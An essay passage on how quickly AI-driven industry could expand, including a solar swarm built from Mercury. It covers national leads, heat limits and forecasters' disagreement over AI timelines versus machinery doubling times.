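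In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss where such a lead might end, including whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They argue that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. They also suggest that an authoritarian country might lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. The equivalence is more plausible if the extra industry also supports more research. An economy that grows by 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, but it also develops new technology during that time, which a country doesn't necessarily do by doubling its number of factories.

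In the discussion where he made his four-year estimate, Kokotajlo agreed that a one-year gap could be decisive but thought it would not arise. Any country with the technology to grow in space could also use it on Earth, he argued, and none would forgo a year of such growth. He compared doing so to the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Another participant replied that a country behind on Earth might get ahead by starting a swarm first, perhaps secretly or while its rivals were busy with each other.

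Suppose the leading economy on Earth starts from today's 20 terawatts and doubles its power use every year. If it could use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, it would be doing so in 13 years. A 3-gigawatt project on Mercury that doubled every eight months would need 17 years to reach the same power. Until then, the country with the leading economy could build its own, much larger seed. Four years later, at the heat limit, machines on Mercury would be using about 50 times as much power as Earth receives from the Sun.

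Once heat limits the work, the advantage of an early start no longer multiplies. A year's lead is then worth one year of launches, or about a twenty-eighth of a 10-gram swarm. But two powers on Mercury would have to share the planet's capacity to radiate heat, and a leader already using all of it could claim that a newcomer's launchers would melt everyone's equipment. The first arrival could use that claim to keep control long after its lead in growth had ended.

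The contest for power may be decided before anyone reaches Mercury. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main challenges of very fast AI progress. The first few doublings on Earth matter far more to the outcome of that contest than whether a complete swarm takes 50 years or 500. In the decades after that, competition could make it hard to hold back. Binder argues in the Forethought interview that it makes a universal agreement to grow slowly unstable, and the same would apply to an agreement to leave Mercury alone.

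### Compared with disagreement over when AI arrives

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do this kind of work, and they change their minds quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in its update for the first quarter of 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that could take over programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he lowered his estimate of how long a task such a system must be able to complete, from three years of human work to one.

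Cotra describes a much wider range in her interview with Wiblin. She says the standard mainstream view, shared by most economists, is that the world of 2050 will have slightly more people and somewhat better technology. The gap between someone who expects automated programming in 2028 and someone who expects no transformation before 2050 is at least 22 years.

The table's range for a complete swarm, 3 to 118 years, is much wider than the disagreement over when AI will arrive. Most of that range comes from doubling time. With monthly doubling, it narrows to 3 to 31 years, about as wide as the disagreement over AI. If two people both expect monthly doubling and a light swarm, any gap between their dates for the swarm will probably come mainly from when they expect AI to arrive. If one expects monthly doubling and the other expects doubling every three years, their dates will be about 90 years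 apart even if they agree exactly about AI.

If advanced AI arrives a year late, the swarm is finished a year late, but an extra month in the machinery's doubling time delays the finish by two and a half years, because the machinery has to double about thirty times. That delay is longer than Kokotajlo's whole revision.
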